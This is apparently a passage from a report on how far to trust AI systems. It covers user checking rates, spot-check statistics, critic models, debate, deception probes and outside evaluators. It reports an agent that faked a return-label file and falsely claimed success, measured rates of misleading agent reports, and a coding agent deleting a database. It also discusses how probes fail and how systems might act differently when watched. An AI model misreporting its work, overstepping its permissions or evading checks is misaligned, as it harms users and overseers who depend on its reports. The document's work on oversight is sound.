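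Its most important finding for trust is that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. This finding comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also received a higher share than average. Ratings fell well below average only where the signs of harm concerned the user's actions or value judgements, and these signs often included regret. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who do not, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the pattern matches what happened with GPT-4o, and a company that looks for misled users among its dissatisfied ones will miss many of them.

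### How often people check

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured visible checking in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges. The table compares conversations that produced an artifact, such as a document or code, with those that did not. Anthropic reports the overall rates and the differences between the two groups, from which the last two columns are calculated.

| What the user did | All conversations | Without an artifact | With an artifact |
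|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

People gave more detailed instructions when they wanted an artifact, such as code or a document, but questioned the result less. Finished-looking work may have seemed reliable to them, or they may have checked it elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. The records would not include those checks, so the figures understate checking by an unknown amount. The figures also cover only one week and users who were probably early adopters.

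Coding agents leave a fuller record, because users can approve actions one at a time, let the agent act without approval, or interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used its agent Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

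Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can correct only the problems they notice. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who lost trust early may have left before their 750th session. The records do not identify which actions were mistakes, so they cannot be used to judge whether the greater freedom was deserved.

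Users may approve actions with little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% alone is not evidence of over-reliance, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were safe. Testing for over-reliance requires measuring how often users approve requests known to be dangerous.

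Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of the command in one approval request with something clearly dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the result shows that giving people accurate information is not enough, since most testers approved a dangerous command displayed on their screen.

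### What people say about their trust

Surveys suggest that people can use AI more while trusting it less. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen as use had grown. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes.

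Software developers show the same pattern. In the annual survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output rose from 31% to 46%. These surveys predate the latest models, and their self-selected respondents may not represent the profession.

Survey answers about checking need particular caution. The 66% includes both people who have once used an answer without evaluating it and people who do so every day. People may also describe what they think they should do rather than what they do. One respondent in a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure (2026) said it was his responsibility to "fact check everything". Visible fact-checking occurred less than a tenth of the time in the Claude conversations, but those records cover different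 people from the F-Secure survey and miss checks made elsewhere.

Lemkin's case shows why someone can say they distrust an AI system and still use it without contradicting themselves. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* quotes him as saying, "I will never trust Replit again". He was using it again within days, and SaaStr later described more than ten applications he had built with agents like Replit's. But he had changed what he relied on them for. He kept his company's main website away from the agents and worked out the mathematics for a valuation calculator before giving them the results. A survey question about trust in AI as a whole would not detect that change.

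People may also rely on a system they distrust because checking takes time. Let $q$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $s$ the share of errors that a check would find, $L$ the time lost to an error that nobody finds, and $c$ the time a check takes. Checking saves time on average only if

$$q\,s\,L>c$$

Suppose a user expects one answer in five to be wrong, and a five-minute check would find 80% of errors. If an undetected error wastes 20 minutes, checking saves $0.2\times 0.8\times 20=3.2$ minutes on average, less than the five minutes it takes. The user is better off accepting the answer unchecked, even if they have little trust in it. If an undetected error wastes an hour, checking saves 9.6 minutes on average and is worth doing.

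The calculation depends on the user's estimate of $q$, which a self-report can change. If the system sounds so confident that the user comes to expect only one answer in 20 to be wrong, the expected saving in the second case falls to 2.4 minutes, and the user stops checking. If that confidence was unfounded, the user is then less likely to find the errors that would have corrected the estimate.

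## Checks that do not depend on the system's own account

An independent check provides evidence about a system's reliability that the system did not write. Running a program, looking up a citation and reading a database log are everyday examples.

### Random spot checks

The simplest approach is to pick some of a system's outputs at random and find out whether they are right. If a share $p$ of all outputs are failures, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only 4.9% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

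$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 random checks find no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. One failure raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a failure.

This calculation holds only under four conditions. First, the sample must be random, so the calculation does not apply to someone who checks only the answers that look odd.

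Second, the checker must be able to recognise a failure. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. If a checker catches a share $s$ of failures and finds none in a sample of $n$, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $3/(ns)$. At 44%, finding no failures in a sample of 300 shows only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%.

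Third, the system and its use must stay the same. A new version of the model or a new kind of task requires a new sample.

Fourth, the system must behave the same whether or not someone is checking it. Otherwise, even a long track record can be misleading. The best protection is to draw the sample after the system has finished its work, so that it cannot recognise the chosen cases. The checks also have to continue in ordinary use, because a system might recognise a trial period.

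Inspecting an agent's finished product may not be enough. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to forward an email with a return label to its user's friend. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

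Zhang and colleagues compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents had seen and done. They used 477 tasks in simulated applications, each with some pressure to misreport, such as an order from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. Excluding runs it could not decide, a judge model classified reports as materially misleading in 24.8% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. The judge did not assess intent, and it left about 15% of Astra's runs undecided.

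For Claude Opus 5, finding no misleading reports in 472 runs would put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of such reports. But the tasks were not a random sample of real use, many were variants of one another, and the judge may have missed some cases. The limit is therefore weak evidence of how often the model misleads its users.

### Help from a second model

A second model might help people recognise failures they can't recognise themselves. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. A model trained to criticise code, CriticGPT, caught more of these bugs than experienced reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per example. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as it did and reported fewer false ones.

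The kind of help people get when checking an AI's claims matters. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They asked people to judge sentences written by Google's Gemini and showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain.

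People with no help correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With only the search results and quotations, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Evidence alone was therefore the only form of help that improved judgement when the fact-checker was right without harming it when the fact-checker was wrong.

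In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were on their own.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied harder questions, on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They therefore benefited mostly by adopting the model's correct answers. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped on some tasks but not on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was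 acting deceptively.

### Debate

A critic may also be wrong or misleading. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, so exposing the other's errors helps each model win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one assigned answer, which could be right or wrong.

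| What people saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate (group that later held a discussion) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate (group that later held a discussion with two models) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose in all three debate groups, but only the first group's increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies in the first and last rows differ by about nine points, which a rough calculation suggests could be due to chance. The later discussions added no significant improvement. People were still wrong in more than a third of cases after a debate, so debate makes an answer easier to judge but does not show whether it is right.

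An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the main result. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it. But Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round version, and experiments with two-sided explanations were too small to be conclusive. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but has not consistently helped otherwise. This may be because debaters can quote the text, which gives the judge better evidence than a model's assertions.

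### When models share errors

A second model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common, even when the two models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

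Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a user accepts an answer when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so about 0.4% of the agreed answers are wrong. But if both are wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 3.4% of the agreed answers are wrong, roughly eight times as many.

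*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists ways to make a reviewing model more independent. The reviewer can work without seeing the conversation that produced the answer, without remembering earlier reviews, and without a subordinate role that might encourage deference. It can also come from another developer, though this does not guarantee different errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on detecting fabricated citations, and two of them missed the same 30. The paper suggests that such cases may require looking up the citation in a database, which does not rely on another model's judgement.

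### Detectors that read internal states

Some detectors bypass the model's statements and examine its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The simplest is a linear probe. To train one, researchers:

1. collect passages labelled honest or deceptive
2. run the passages through the model and record its activations, $h$, at a chosen layer
3. fit a set of weights, $w$, and a constant, $b$, so that the formula below gives high values for deceptive passages and low values for honest ones
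4. choose a threshold that keeps false alarms on honest passages acceptably rare
5. test the probe on new passages

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of passages, which may not be deception. For instance, if the deceptive passages are all role-play, it may learn to detect role-play.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on reasoning versions of those models.

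High overall scores can hide many missed cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports. Its AUROC was 0.979, close to perfect, but the share of runs with false claims that it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

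The false alarm rates apply to single turns, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If the probe scored every turn and its errors were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs. The sample contained only 37 runs with false claims. The probe read the activations of a different model as it processed the agents' transcripts, so it did not measure what the agents themselves represented as true.

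*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of whether internal states add information. Two versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, so nobody could tell from the words alone which was false. A larger and more flexible probe of the model's internal states caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

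Even this detector would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials were false, it would flag 94 of them and 297 true denials, so only 24% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would justify a closer look but not the conclusion that the model had lied.

The probe was trained largely on artificial data. Hollinsworth and colleagues aimed only to detect statements that a model represents as false, so the probe could miss a model that misleads by choosing which true facts to report.

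Detectors may also fail after further training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376, worse than chance, after reinforcement learning, although nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information may remain in the activations. In cases where probes trained only on obedient contexts failed, probes trained on both obedient and deceptive contexts separated true from false answers perfectly. Developers would therefore need training examples that resemble the deception they want to detect.

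Using a detector in the training reward is riskier. As with training against confessed misconduct, a model can improve its score by becoming honest or by lying in ways the detector misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which detectors that score individual tokens became highly vulnerable, while two other designs remained robust. A developer who trains against a detector therefore needs a separate check, not used in training, to find out whether the model has become honest.

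### Outside evaluators

Users of commercial models cannot see the models' internal states or training records, so they need someone with access to examine that information. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the tests showed some sycophancy in both companies' models.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and would be able to observe training and talk to staff. Such access could reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

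By early October, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funding.

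CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet named an evaluator but was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

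The main dispute is over what evaluators can publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

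Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

These terms determine how much readers should trust a favourable report. If a company can block unfavourable findings, the public will see favourable reports whether or not the model is safe, so a favourable report is weak evidence of safety. Disclosing redactions helps because readers at least learn that something is missing.

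Even a fully independent evaluator faces technical limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators learn much about a model beyond the specific settings they test. Embedded access partly addresses this problem by letting evaluators also examine how a model was trained and what it did in real use.

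### Assurance and incident reporting

Engineers of aircraft and power grids have long had to justify confidence in systems they cannot test exhaustively. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies their approach to machine learning in physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots. Its evidence ends in 2024 and it does not focus on chatbots, but its argument about assurance is relevant to them.

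The committee contrasts the best image classifier, which was 97.0% accurate on a standard test, with safety-critical systems, which commonly require an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. Spot checks cannot in practice show that errors are rarer than that, because by the $3/n$ rule it would take about three billion random checks without a failure.

The committee therefore wants engineers to make the whole system safe even though its learned components will sometimes fail. They can add fault detection, for example, or radar and lidar sensors that still work when a camera fails to recognise an object. If components fail independently, a few imperfect ones can be enough. Six components that each fail 3% of the time would all fail together less than once in a billion uses:

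$$0.03^6\approx 7\times10^{-10}$$

Language models are not independent checks on one another, because their errors overlap. A safeguard of a different kind, such as a database backup that an agent cannot delete, is more likely to work when the model fails.

The committee also calls for an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents and near misses, and for developers to be required to correct known causes in systems already in use. Near misses can reveal a fault before it does harm. For AI agents, METR has proposed that investigators examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged an agent's behaviour.

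In the chapter on public confidence, the National Academies states that its report "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems that use machine learning. This fits the case for calibrated trust, because good safeguards justify confidence in a particular system for a particular use, not in the technology as a whole.

### Matching checks to stakes

Users can check an AI system's answers more when an error would do more harm. Checking everything can remove the benefit of using AI, because if verifying an answer takes as long as producing it, the user might as well do the work alone.

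Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week, of which 50 could cause serious harm, such as payments or deletions. A user could check all 50 and a random 50 of the rest, which takes a tenth of the effort of checking everything. If the random checks found no failures in six weeks, or 300 outputs, the user could estimate that the failure rate for routine outputs is below about 1%, provided the four conditions hold.

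People can also check the outputs the system is least confident about. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly by itself. When people with access to its evidence took over the 280 sentences it was least confident about, about 15% of the total, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The study measured confidence by how often the fact-checker reached the same verdict in 50 attempts, and this measure was fairly well calibrated.

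Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar arrangement, partly because their model's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. Also, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Selecting by confidence therefore requires confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and a checker who is more accurate than the system on the doubtful answers.

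Choosing which outputs to check by their stakes avoids relying on the system's confidence, but the user has to know the stakes in advance. The rounding error in Jason Lemkin's valuation calculator, for example, was in work that had seemed routine. Random checks of routine work are therefore still necessary, because they can find errors that the user did not expect and the system did not flag.
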